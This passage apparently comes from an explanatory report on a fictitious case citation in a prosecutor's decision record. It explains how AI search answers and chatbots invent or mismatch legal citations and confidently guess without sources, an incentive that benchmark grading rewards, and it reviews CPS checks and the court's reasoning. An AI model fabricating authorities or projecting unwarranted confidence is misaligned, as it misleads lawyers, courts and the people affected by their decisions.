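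There may also be more cases than the two known. Lawyers found the first false citation while preparing for a contested hearing, and the second came to light because a family decided to sue. No published account describes the CPS finding a false citation through a routine check of its own files. When Sweeting gave judgment on 8 July and noted the steps taken to prevent a repetition, the *R v J* record was already eleven weeks old. The child's lawyers did not see it for another three months.

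## How an internet search can return a case that does not exist

If the Guardian's information is right, *R v J* came from an AI search answer, a short text that a language model writes from web pages found by a search engine. A fictitious case can get into the answer at several stages.

It is not known which search engine the prosecutor used, but the best-studied AI search answers are Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on health questions, reports that 2.5 billion users see them each month.

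### From the query to the answer

Google decides for each query whether to show an AI Overview, and it does not publish its criteria. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches from servers in Virginia and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. The rate for law and government topics was only 9.6%, but a lawyer who types a full question about child defendants is probably much more likely to see an AI Overview than one who types a case name.

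A false case can enter at this point if the user supplies part of it. Someone who half remembers a judgment might type the wrong name or year, and the answer may build on the mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about people who use AI without a lawyer, suggests that a model will probably accept a user's mistaken legal premise and reason from it, but the paper did not measure how often this happens.

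The search engine then retrieves pages that seem relevant and passes their text to the large language model (LLM). Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It is meant to limit the model to what the pages contain. Xu and colleagues quote Google as saying that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

A search may find nothing relevant, either because no page answers the question or because the publisher of the right page has closed it to search engines. An ordinary search would then return poor links or none. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that Google often shows an AI Overview even when its search cannot match specific web pages. The overview in Schwartz's example was harmless because it only suggested that the user had mistyped. If the user enters a properly worded legal question,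 the model may instead write an answer from patterns it learned in training.

A search can also work as intended and return a page that cites a fictitious case, such as a blog post that someone wrote with a chatbot. The model then copies the reference accurately. News reports have now printed the reference for *R v J*, so a later search could return it from one of them, perhaps without the warning that the case does not exist.

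Next, the language model writes the answer in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the query, the retrieved text and the words so far. This process does not require it to look up references in a register of judgments.

One possible error is attaching the name of one real case to the number of another. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an American example, in which a model attached the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* to a reference that belongs to *Malcolm v National Gypsum Co*. English criminal cases may be especially easy to confuse this way, because many of their names consist of initials and differ by only a letter or two.

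The model can also complete a citation by pattern. In legal writing, a number nearly always follows "[2024] EWCA Crim", so the model is likely to produce one even if neither the retrieved pages nor the training data contain the right number. The result has the same form as a genuine neutral citation.

Finally, the search engine displays the text with links to its sources. Every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one link, and the median was eight. To test whether the linked pages supported the text, the researchers split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used another language model to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, and a cited page contradicted 2.7%. For the rest of the unsupported claims, the cited pages conflicted with one another.

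The true figure may be lower, because the comparison left out social media and video pages. Even if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, about 5.3% of claims would be unsupported. A citation completed by pattern would normally be among the claims that no cited page mentions. A false case copied from a web page would count as supported, because the researchers did not check whether the sources were right.

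The sample ended on 21 April 2026, the same day the *LYC* prosecutor compiled her record. But half of the searches were about sport and all came from the United States, so the sample is a poor guide to how AI Overviews handle English criminal law.

Readers would catch many of these errors if they opened the links, but AI Overviews seem to discourage them from doing so. In a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

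### Why a model answers when it has nothing to go on

A system could avoid most false citations by replying "I don't know" whenever it lacked a source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models so often answer anyway. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The first reason comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

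Their proof begins with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into true and false ones. A language model can be used for this by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts badly must also write false statements, at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error rate.

For arbitrary facts, the size of the problem depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. Nobody can count those directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate. If many items in a sample have turned up exactly once, there are probably many others that have not turned up at all. So the share of facts that appear once in the training data, called the singleton rate, indicates how often the model will go wrong:

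error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data, and pretraining tends to make it small. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once. With 364 wrong dates for each person and a billion training examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. If δ is zero, the model will give a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

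This result concerns models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for "I don't know" replies.

A judgment's number is arbitrary, like a birthday, so a reader could not work out from the facts or law of *R v JTB* that its number is 20. A leading case's citation may appear thousands of times in the training data, but a routine Court of Appeal decision may appear only once or not at all.

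*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) provides some support for this. An annotator checked every statute and precedent that language models mentioned in their answers to a bar exam writing task, and found that 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% for statutes. The rarity of precedents in the training data would explain the gap, since people quote most statutes far more often than most judgments, but the study did not test this.

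### Grading that rewards guessing

The second reason comes from the later stages of training, when developers refine the model and measure it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as either right or wrong. On those nine, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

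Suppose that two models each answer 100 requests for a case citation, and that both get 60 right. For the other 40, Model A replies "I don't know", while Model B guesses a citation each time, and one in ten of its guesses is right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong | 0 | 36 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 60 | 64 |
| Score with 3 points off for each error | 60 | −44 |

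A lawyer would be much better off with Model A, because Model B produces 36 false citations that look just like its 64 correct ones. The usual scoring method still ranks Model B higher.

The penalty of 3 comes from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The paper gives 2 for this threshold, which seems to be a slip.) An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. Each of Model B's guesses has an expected score of 0.1 − 2.7, or −2.6, so the model would do better to abstain.

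Kalai and colleagues base this argument on the scoring rules and their survey of benchmarks. They did not train the same model under both kinds of grading, so although the incentive is hard to dispute, the size of its effect on any real product is unknown.

A search engine gives the model real pages to copy from, so a fact's rarity in the training data matters less. The researchers accept that search reduces hallucination, but note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. Google says it shows AI Overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", which should limit such guesses. But Schwartz found that these overviews often appear when the search has matched no specific page, which is hard to reconcile with Google's policy.

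### How often the tools get the law wrong

The best-known hallucination rates are now old. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general chatbots about US federal court cases and reported rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. These tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

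Dahl and colleagues counted any mismatch between an answer and the actual law, including a wrong account of a real judgment, so neither range is a rate of invented cases.

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few comparisons that include England. The researchers took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit posts and asked three leading models of late 2024 which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers checked the models' summaries against the real provisions. For London, 55% of the answers contained an error and 37% a major one, compared with 45% and 24% for Los Angeles.

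Only 0.5% of the answers in the whole study referred to a law that did not exist. Almost all the references were to legislation and 1.4% were to case law, so the study provides very little evidence about invented judgments. It does suggest that error rates measured on American law may understate those for English law.

Liu and colleagues made the most direct measurement of false case citations. They gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default free model at the time, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against two American databases. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match.

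About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for the newest model tested, GPT-5.1, from late 2025. This increase was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The test did not cover any model released in 2026.

Even a low error rate matters to someone who copies several references. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one false case. At 1.23%, the chance is about 12%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and that these cases are less famous, which makes them slower to verify.

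Comparing hallucination rates across studies is risky because the rates depend on the database used for checking, and an incomplete database makes real references look invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a test that scored the same AI-written legal texts twice, ten weeks apart, against two versions of a national legal register. The measured hallucination rate was 15% to 21% with one version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the other, and the ranking of the four AI systems also changed.

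The test by Magesh and colleagues seems to be the most recent independent test of the specialist legal tools. *Commit or Abstain?*, from October 2026, still relies on its figures of 17% to 33%. The tools may well have improved since that test, but no published figure shows by how much.

Oumi, an AI company working for the New York Times, tested AI Overviews, the AI answers in Google's search results, before and after Google moved them to a newer model. It ran 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, but did not test legal questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

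The Decoder adds that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October. The share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable from their links therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. This explains how one study could lead to both The Decoder's headline and Webb's (2026), *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A correct answer with the wrong source is of limited use to a lawyer who needs an authority.

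The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The second kind of error could easily mislead a prosecutor in England, since Scotland has its own criminal law.

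The tools have improved a great deal since 2023, though not steadily. There seems to be no published measurement of how often AI search answers invent English criminal cases, which would be the figure most relevant to *R v J*.

### Testing the explanation against *R v J*

Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five types: a case that does not exist, a name that does not match the reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the point. *R v J* belongs to the first type.

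The table compares how well the fictitious citation's known features fit three possible origins: an AI search answer, a slip by the prosecutor, and a copied error.

| Feature | AI search answer | Slip of memory or typing | Error copied from a page or document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct form, but no such judgment | Expected | Possible | Expected, if the original had it |
| Year, court and number all differ from those of *R v JTB* | Expected | Hard to explain | Expected, if the original had them |
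| Name close to *R v JTB* | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| "CPS –" before the name | Possibly the label of a source | Possibly her own shorthand | Possibly the title of a page or file |
| Several uncontroversial principles attached to it | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The differences in year, court and number are the strongest evidence against a simple slip. The principles are less useful for telling an AI error from a human one. Rose quotes the judges as saying that the child's barrister accepted several of them as "non-controversial". An AI search answer can easily combine sound law from a real page with a citation generated to fit the usual pattern, but a prosecutor who knew the law and wrote down the wrong reference would produce the same combination.

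People made citation errors before language models existed. An automated checker built by Liu and colleagues found several in older briefs to American state supreme courts. Wholly invented cases were rarer, though the researchers point to one in a Puerto Rico court in 2009. That rarity makes an AI origin for *R v J* more likely.

It is much harder to tell an AI search answer from a copied error, because the answer may have repeated a false case from a web page. The prosecutor's browsing history or a saved copy of the page might show which it was. Repeating her search would not, even with the same words. Curran and colleagues found that models often gave different responses to identical questions, and Google changes the model behind its AI Overviews. A search for *R v J* today may also return news reports about the fictitious case.

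## The checks that should catch a false citation

Wherever the reference to *R v J* came from, anyone who searched for it in a legal database would have had reason to doubt it. The prosecutor could have done that in April 2026, and so presumably could the Chief Crown Prosecutor who confirmed her decision.

### A worked check of *R v J*

Find Case Law, the National Archives' free database of judgments from 2001 onwards, is a good place to start. A genuine case has its own page there, with the name, the neutral citation and the text. The page for the Court of Appeal's *R v BXQ* (2025) is typical of cases with anonymous defendants. No such page can exist for [2024] EWCA Crim 3529. A search may now bring up *LYC*, which quotes the reference, so the reader has to check that a result is the cited judgment and not a later one that mentions it.

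Searching by name is less reliable. "R v J" would fit any anonymous defendant with that initial, and a hurried reader could mistake a real case of that name for the one in the record.

A failed search does not quite prove that a case is fictitious either, because databases have gaps. Cases about children or pending trials may be especially hard to find. The *BXQ* page opens with a warning that nobody may publish anything that identifies the case, except the anonymised judgment, until the Crown Court proceedings end. A prosecutor who could not find *R v J* might have assumed that similar restrictions had kept it offline.

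The number removes that doubt. The Court of Appeal's *ABJ -v- Rex, and BDN -v- Rex* (2024), dated 24 December, is number 1597 in the Criminal Division's sequence for the year. *Rex -v- BGI and another* (2024), from five days earlier, is number 1591. To reach 3529, the judges would have had to give another 1,932 judgments in the last week of December, more than in the whole year up to then.

Citation numbers do not follow dates exactly. The Court of Appeal's *R v AYP* (2024) is dated 23 May, but its number is 952, which the court would have reached in early August at the year's average pace. The court may have assigned the number only when the written judgment was ready. Some 2024 judgments may therefore have numbers a little above 1597, but none could be near 3529.

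This check takes a minute or two and requires no legal knowledge. It works even when a database is incomplete, because the reader needs only one genuine judgment from the end of the year.

The last step is to check that the cited case supports the proposition. The press accounts do not set out the principles that the prosecutor attributed to *R v J*, so readers cannot fully repeat this step. In the replacement citation, *R v JTB*, the House of Lords held that Parliament had abolished the old defence that a child under 14 did not know the act was seriously wrong. A prosecutor could properly cite the case on that point, but it would be a much less obvious source for a principle about when the public interest requires prosecuting a child.

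### Repeating the check on the extradition cases

In *Tobosaru*, the false citation for *Vlad v Romania* used the number 2060 for 2017, and the one for *Jeziorski v Poland* used 3885 for 2019. High Court numbers go higher than those of the Criminal Division, so neither number looks absurd.

The two CPS judgments of 2026 give a rough idea of how high the numbers run in a year. *Tobosaru* was number 1720 on 8 July and *LYC* was number 2778 on 29 October, a pace of about nine a day. At that rate the High Court would finish the year near 3,370. By this standard 3885 is suspiciously high, but 2019 may have been a busier year, so a careful reader would look up a judgment from December 2019 before drawing a conclusion. The number 2060 would fall in August and is not suspicious.

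| Citation | What the number shows | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 | Far beyond the court's output for 2024 | The number alone |
| *Jeziorski v Poland* [2019] EWHC 3885 (Admin) | High enough to be suspicious | A database search |
| *Vlad v Romania* [2017] EWHC 2060 (Admin) | Nothing unusual | A database search |
| *R v JTB* [2009] UKHL 20, if the claimant was right that it does not contain the principles | Nothing unusual, because the case is real | Reading the judgment |

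Sweeting did not say whether either of the extradition numbers belongs to a different case. If number 2060 of 2017 is a real judgment about, say, planning permission, a clerk or computer program that checks only whether the number exists will approve the citation. The check also has to confirm that the name and number belong to the same case.

### What CPS rules required in April 2026

The CPS already had rules that should have prevented the error if it came from an AI search answer. In February 2025 the UK government (2025) published its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* for civil servants, in which it warned that AI outputs "are not always accurate, you must verify them". Four months later the CPS (2025) published its AI vision, *How the CPS will use Artificial Intelligence*, in which it called for a trained checker and a responsible individual, as EconoTimes reported.

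The CPS's definition of AI, taken from the Playbook, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A search engine that writes a paragraph in reply to a query easily fits this definition, so the rules on checking would have applied to that paragraph.

The prosecutor may not have thought of herself as using AI. Lawyers who open a chatbot have chosen an AI tool and can be expected to remember the rules, but a search engine may give them an AI answer they didn't ask for. Someone who didn't think she had used AI would naturally describe the error as "legal research using the internet", as the CPS did. A rule about using AI is easy to miss in that situation, whereas "look up every case you cite" applies however the lawyer found the case.

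The CPS told the Guardian, in remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces, that its AI policy also rules out using AI to make legal decisions. It is unclear whether this policy was in force in April, or how the CPS applies it to research. A prosecutor who reads an AI answer about the law and then decides the case personally has not used AI to make the decision, but the answer may still have influenced it. The requirement for "human checks for accuracy" is more useful here, although the published accounts do not explain what a check involves. It could mean reading a paragraph for sense, which would not have exposed *R v J*, or opening every case cited in it, which would have.

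Scotland's prosecution service, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service (COPFS), takes a different approach and undertakes not to "use unapproved AI tools" for its work (COPFS, 2025). This would rule out an AI search answer unless COPFS had approved the search engine's AI feature, but staff would again have to recognise the answer as AI-generated. COPFS is less strict than the CPS about checking. It promises that a qualified member of staff will check AI-assisted output "where necessary", so someone has to decide when a check is needed.

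### The tools CPS staff were given

The CPS has been keen to use AI. In 2024 more than 400 of its staff tried Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant, for summarising case notes, analysing data and preparing internal documents, according to Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence*. In May 2025 the CPS gave notice that it planned to buy Copilot for a large number of staff, writing that it had set out to use AI to "change the game". The notices collected under the CPS's *Microsoft Co-Pilot* (2025) show that it ended that procurement in December 2025, but they give no reason. The CPS may have obtained Copilot another way, so the notices do not show which assistant, if any, the *LYC* prosecutor had on her computer.

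The CPS's letter-writing tool is better documented. *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, an official transparency record from August 2025, describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that drafts letters and emails from templates. Thirty people were testing it and had made 230 requests. The CPS listed hallucination as a main risk and relied on human checks to address it, with support from training, a usage policy and regular audits. An author, a reviewer and an approver would each see a letter before it went out.

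These checks suit letters fairly well because the tool draws its facts from the CPS case management system, so a reviewer can compare a draft with the file. But a reviewer can't verify a case citation from the file and has to look it up in a legal database. A reviewer who compares a decision record only with the evidence will not notice that one of its authorities is fictitious.

The CPS also had its strongest safeguards where the risk was lowest. A supplier had tested the letter tool's security, and CPS staff had held workshops on its possible harms, even though the tool played no part in decisions. But prosecutors can research the law with a public search engine without any procurement, pilot or approval.

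### Supervision and the Chief Crown Prosecutor

The *LYC* prosecutor also worked in a rape and serious sexual offences unit at a time when the CPS was supervising those units more closely than usual. In mid-September 2025 it had begun a year of extra assurance for their prosecutors, giving them more feedback on live cases. She compiled her record seven months into that year. Nobody has reported whether this case was among those examined.

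The CPS had also replaced its main internal quality check with a "Case Strategy Assessment", in which managers discuss whether a prosecutor's overall approach to a case is sound. A manager could complete this assessment and agree with the strategy without looking up any of the cited authorities.

The annual report suggests that the CPS's senior managers did not see invented citations as a major problem. The report went to Parliament in July 2026, months after the CPS told the High Court that AI had probably produced *Vlad* and *Jeziorski*. Its table of principal risks mentions AI governance only as a remedy for the risk of falling behind technologically. The entry on poor casework lists inspections, monitoring and legal guidance among its remedies but does not mention AI errors. None of the eleven performance indicators measures whether prosecutors state the law correctly.

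The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision in *LYC* on 27 April, four working days after the prosecutor made it. The published accounts mention no other check on the decision, and the record still went forward with three references to *R v J*. The accounts do not reveal whether the Chief Crown Prosecutor read the full record or a summary. A senior reviewer would normally concentrate on whether the evidence was strong enough and whether prosecuting someone so young was justified. Those were the most important questions, and a reviewer could answer both carefully without looking up a case.

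The CPS's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) came into force on 17 November, less than three weeks after the judgment, and replaced all earlier editions. None of its eleven section headings or four annexes concerns AI or the citation of authorities. It does address a problem close to the one in *LYC* by allowing the police to seek early advice from prosecutors on difficult public interest decisions about sexual activity where both children are under 16. The guidance is mainly about how cases pass between investigators and the CPS, so it is not very surprising that it doesn't cover legal research. The CPS may have put new rules on citations in internal instructions.

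### Why a second reader misses the error

People tend to accept what a machine produces without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. The field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results is consistent with this bias. But the experiment measured only clicks, and some people who did not click may already have had a good answer. Casual searchers also have less reason to check than a lawyer does.

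The CPS cases suggest that AI is only part of the explanation. In *Tobosaru*, the barrister who repeated the citations was relying on another lawyer's work, as lawyers routinely do. A false citation passed on this way no longer looks AI-generated, so the second reader may not think of warnings about chatbots.

Checking is also unrewarding when errors are rare. At the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, 1.23% of citations were false, so a lawyer would have to look up about 81 on average to find one. For the newest model they tested, the average would be about 15. A lawyer who has looked up 50 genuine cases in a row may well stop checking, and will usually suffer no consequences. Better AI tools could make this worse, because people check less as errors become rarer.

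Adding reviewers helps less when they rely on each other to check the citations. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses one false citation in five. If they work independently, both will miss only one in 25. But if the second assumes that the first has looked up the cases, the pair will still miss one in five. This could have happened in *Tobosaru*. CPS managers blamed the reviewing lawyer for not checking and also planned to speak to the barristers for not noticing, but each side could have thought that the other was responsible.

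Time pressure probably contributes. The CPS's annual report says that high and rising caseloads have strained staff and made it harder to progress "the most serious and sensitive cases". Workload may explain why a lawyer uses a search engine, but it is a weak excuse for not opening the result. Looking up one case takes minutes, and the prosecutor in *LYC* had about two months between the solicitors' request for a review and her decision.

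The public record doesn't show how often human review works. It consists almost entirely of failures, because nobody outside the office hears about a false citation that a reviewer catches before the document goes out.

### Trusted sources

The CPS concluded from *LYC* that it should cite case law only from trusted legal sources. This is the simplest remedy, and it costs little because Find Case Law and BAILII are free. Subscription services add summaries and indexes. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting lets registered users without a subscription read three law reports a month, which is too few for a busy prosecutor.

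The rule would have prevented all three false citations if the lawyers had followed it, because no trusted source contains the cases. But it depends on the same people who did not check before. A prosecutor can still copy a reference from an AI search answer, and a supervisor who reads the finished record cannot tell where the reference came from.

"Trusted" also needs a definition. Most lawyers would probably count commercial research tools with AI features as trusted, but the ones Magesh and colleagues tested also hallucinated. The rule would be clearer if it required the lawyer to open the judgment itself in a database, wherever the search began.

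### Automatic checking

Neutral citations have a fixed format, so a short program can find every one in a document. The program could then look each one up in a register of judgments, check that the case name matches, and flag any number above the highest the court reached that year. The number check alone would have caught *R v J*. The name check would have caught *Vlad* and *Jeziorski* even if their numbers belong to other cases.

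The CPS could build such a program into the casework app that prosecutors already use for charging decisions, or into its replacement case management system. The main burden would be keeping the register complete and having staff deal with false alarms.

False alarms could be numerous. If prosecutors cite 10,000 cases, of which 100 are false, and the register lacks 5% of the real ones, the program will flag all 100 false citations and 495 genuine ones, so only about one warning in six will be right. Staff may then start to dismiss the warnings, which would give the automatic check the same weakness as the human one. The CPS could reduce this risk by treating the two kinds of warning differently. A case number that is too high for its year is almost certainly an error and could block the document, while a case that is merely missing from the register could prompt a request for the lawyer to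 upload a copy.

No check of this kind can show that a real case supports the point it is cited for. If the prosecutor had cited *R v JTB* from the start, the citation would have passed the program's check, and the claimant would still have had the same complaint about the principles.

### Links and signatures

The CPS could also require prosecutors to link every case they cite to its judgment. The prosecutor, who is best placed to check the citation, would have had to look for a page for *R v J* and would have discovered within minutes that there was none. Later readers, including defence solicitors, could open the judgment with one click.

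The extra work would be small. If each of the 485,000 cases the CPS prosecuted last year had one authority that took two minutes to find and link, the total would be about 16,000 hours. The real total might be much lower, because many routine cases involve no disputed point of law. The CPS reports that its casework app saved 235,000 hours in the same year.

A lawyer can paste a link without reading the page, and an AI system can supply a link to a real judgment on a different subject. Readers without an account can't use links to subscription databases, so the CPS would do better to require a link to the free version wherever one exists.

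A signed statement that the lawyer has read every authority would help address whether each case supports the proposition it is cited for. Links and programs leave that question open, and only a person who has read the case can answer it. The statement would also make clear who is responsible, which would help with the confusion between reviewers. But signing is quicker than reading, and people sign routine declarations without much thought. Lawyers already have a professional duty not to mislead the court with false authorities, and it did not prevent the errors in *Tobosaru*. A signature would probably work best alongside a required link and a paragraph number for each proposition, because a lawyer can hardly supply the paragraph number honestly without opening the judgment.

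These measures would mostly protect future documents, but the CPS could also run the automatic check over its existing decision records to find out whether *R v J* was an isolated mistake. It could start with cases where the defence has never seen the prosecutor's reasons. The CPS has announced no such search, only the review of one extradition lawyer's 78 other cases after *Tobosaru*.

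## Why the court held that the false citation did not affect the outcome

To win, the child's lawyers had to show that the decision to continue the prosecution was unlawful. A false citation does not prove that by itself, because a prosecutor can cite the wrong source for a correct rule. Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall therefore looked at the rules the prosecutor had applied.

### The reasoning on the fifth ground

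The passage quoted by Rose is short. Set out as steps, the judges' argument is:

1. The prosecutor's record attributed certain principles to *R v J*, which does not exist.
2. The "real question", as the child's barrister accepted, is whether the prosecutor misstated the law or contradicted CPS guidance in any of them.
3. She also accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial.
4. She criticised the others, but the judges had already explained why they rejected her criticisms.
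5. Nothing was left that could make the decision unlawful, so the ground was unarguable.

At step 2 the judges included principles that the prosecutor had derived "wrongly from other authority", so the test also covered her replacement citation, *R v JTB*. The claimant's lawyers said that the principles were not in that case either, but under this test the claimant could lose even if they were right.

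The judges found two other grounds arguable but called this one unarguable, probably because it added nothing to the rest of the case. The press accounts omit the principles themselves, so it is hard to say how strong the barrister's criticisms were.

Steps 2 and 3 rest on concessions. The judges said the barrister "rightly" made the first, so they evidently agreed with it, but they did not have to decide between competing arguments. Another court would probably give the point less weight than if the two sides had disputed it.

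There was at least one argument that the false citation made the decision unlawful. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), an asylum case, the Court of Appeal accepted that a mistake about an existing fact can have that effect. The true fact must be uncontentious and verifiable, the claimant must not be responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning. A claimant could argue that the existence of a judgment is a fact, that both sides agree *R v J* does not exist, and that the child had nothing to do with the error. The last condition would be difficult to meet, because if the principles were good law, the prosecutor could have applied them without *R v J*.

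### What *R v JTB* decided

In *R v JTB* (2009), the House of Lords had to decide whether a child could escape conviction by proving that he had not known his act was seriously wrong. The appellant had committed sexual offences when he was 12 and told the police he had not thought he was doing wrong. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence, and the boy then pleaded guilty to twelve counts.

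For centuries, judges treated children under seven as incapable of crime. Parliament raised that age to eight in 1933 and to ten in 1963. Courts presumed that a child between that age and 14 was *doli incapax*, or incapable of wrongdoing, unless the prosecution proved that the child knew the act was seriously wrong, not just naughty.

The presumption sometimes produced strange results. In a 1981 case, boys of 13 and 11 broke into a school, stole things and emptied 12 tubes of duplicating ink around the building. Magistrates convicted them because ordinary boys of their ages would have known better. The High Court quashed the convictions because the prosecution had brought no evidence about what these two boys understood.

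Section 34 of the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 abolished the "rebuttable presumption". The appellant's lawyers argued that this only moved the burden of proof, so a child could still use the defence by proving that he lacked understanding. Lord Phillips agreed that the presumption and the defence were different, and that the wording of section 34 did not settle the matter.

Lord Phillips found the answer in the history of the Act. The government had consulted in 1997 on abolishing the presumption or reversing it, and only reversal would have kept the defence. It chose abolition. Lord Goodhart twice proposed an amendment to let a child prove the defence. He withdrew it the first time, and the House of Lords voted it down the second. One minister, Lord Falconer, had suggested that a child with genuine learning difficulties might still be able to use the defence, but Lord Phillips thought this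 was inconsistent with the other ministers' statements. All five judges dismissed the appeal.

A prosecutor applying the evidential stage of the test to a case against an 11-year-old therefore does not need evidence that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. The prosecution must still prove every other element of the offence, including any intention it requires.

*R v JTB* did not change the public interest stage, because the Lords did not discuss when it is right to prosecute a guilty child. After the decision, a child's understanding no longer matters to guilt, but maturity and culpability still count in deciding whether a prosecution is in the public interest. There is no published report that the *LYC* prosecutor treated a child's understanding as irrelevant to the public interest.

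### A prosecutor who did not follow the guidance

The other half of the judges' test, whether a principle was contrary to CPS guidance, can decide a case. In the High Court's *R (E, S and R) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2011), Lord Justice Munby and Mr Justice McCombe quashed a decision to prosecute a girl for sexual offences against her two younger sisters. She had been 12 at the time and said that a man had groomed and threatened her over the internet.

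Munby set out the 2010 guidance, which required prosecutors to treat the interests of any child involved as a primary consideration and to consider the welfare of both defendant and victim. They also had to consider whether a prosecution would harm the victim's health, and to take "fully" into account the views of other agencies, especially social services. The CPS has since revised its guidance, but the child's best interests are still a primary consideration.

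A group of agencies, including the local authority, the youth offending team and the children's charity NSPCC, had sent the CPS a report on the girl's case. It warned that none of the three children could have therapy during a prosecution, and that the delay would harm their recovery. Only the police thought that a prosecution would be best for the girl.

The prosecutor wrote that she had "considered" the report, but she mentioned only one point from it, that the parents would probably be hostile to a prosecution. Munby could not tell whether she had overlooked the rest, thought it irrelevant, disagreed with it or decided that other factors outweighed it. An acting Chief Crown Prosecutor later confirmed the decision, but this did not cure the fault because the confirmation did not deal with the report either.

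The High Court quashed that prosecutor's decision because she had not properly applied the Code and guidance she cited, both of which were real. The *LYC* prosecutor's decision stood even though she had cited a fictitious case.

The child's lawyers in *LYC* seem to have hoped for a similar result when they reportedly complained that the CPS had taken too little account of professionals' views. That complaint is much harder to win with than one that the CPS took no account of those views, because the lawyers are asking the judges to weigh the factors themselves.

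Judges still enforce guidance for the benefit of children. On 4 September 2026, eight weeks before the *LYC* judgment, the High Court ruled against the Chief Constable of Warwickshire for refusing to delete the record of an allegation against a boy who was eight at the time. Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026) gives three reasons for the ruling: misapplied guidance, a breach of the right to private life, and disability discrimination. But that case was about keeping police records, and judges are especially reluctant to interfere with decisions to prosecute.

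### How rarely a challenge to a prosecutor succeeds

Munby quoted the three reasons for this reluctance that Lord Bingham gave in a 2008 case about the Serious Fraud Office. The law gives the power to prosecute only to particular officials. Their decisions are "polycentric", meaning they depend on many connected questions of policy and public interest, which judges are badly placed to assess. The power is also very broad.

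*R (Joseph) v DPP* [2022] EWHC 131 (Admin) shows how a prosecutor can weigh the public interest when the suspect is a child. A 14-year-old boy appeared to have pushed another boy, who could not swim, off a ledge into a river, where he drowned. The prosecutor found enough evidence for manslaughter but decided that prosecuting would not be in the public interest. She gave significant weight to the suspect's age and also considered that he had acted in jest, had no record and was very unlikely to do it again.

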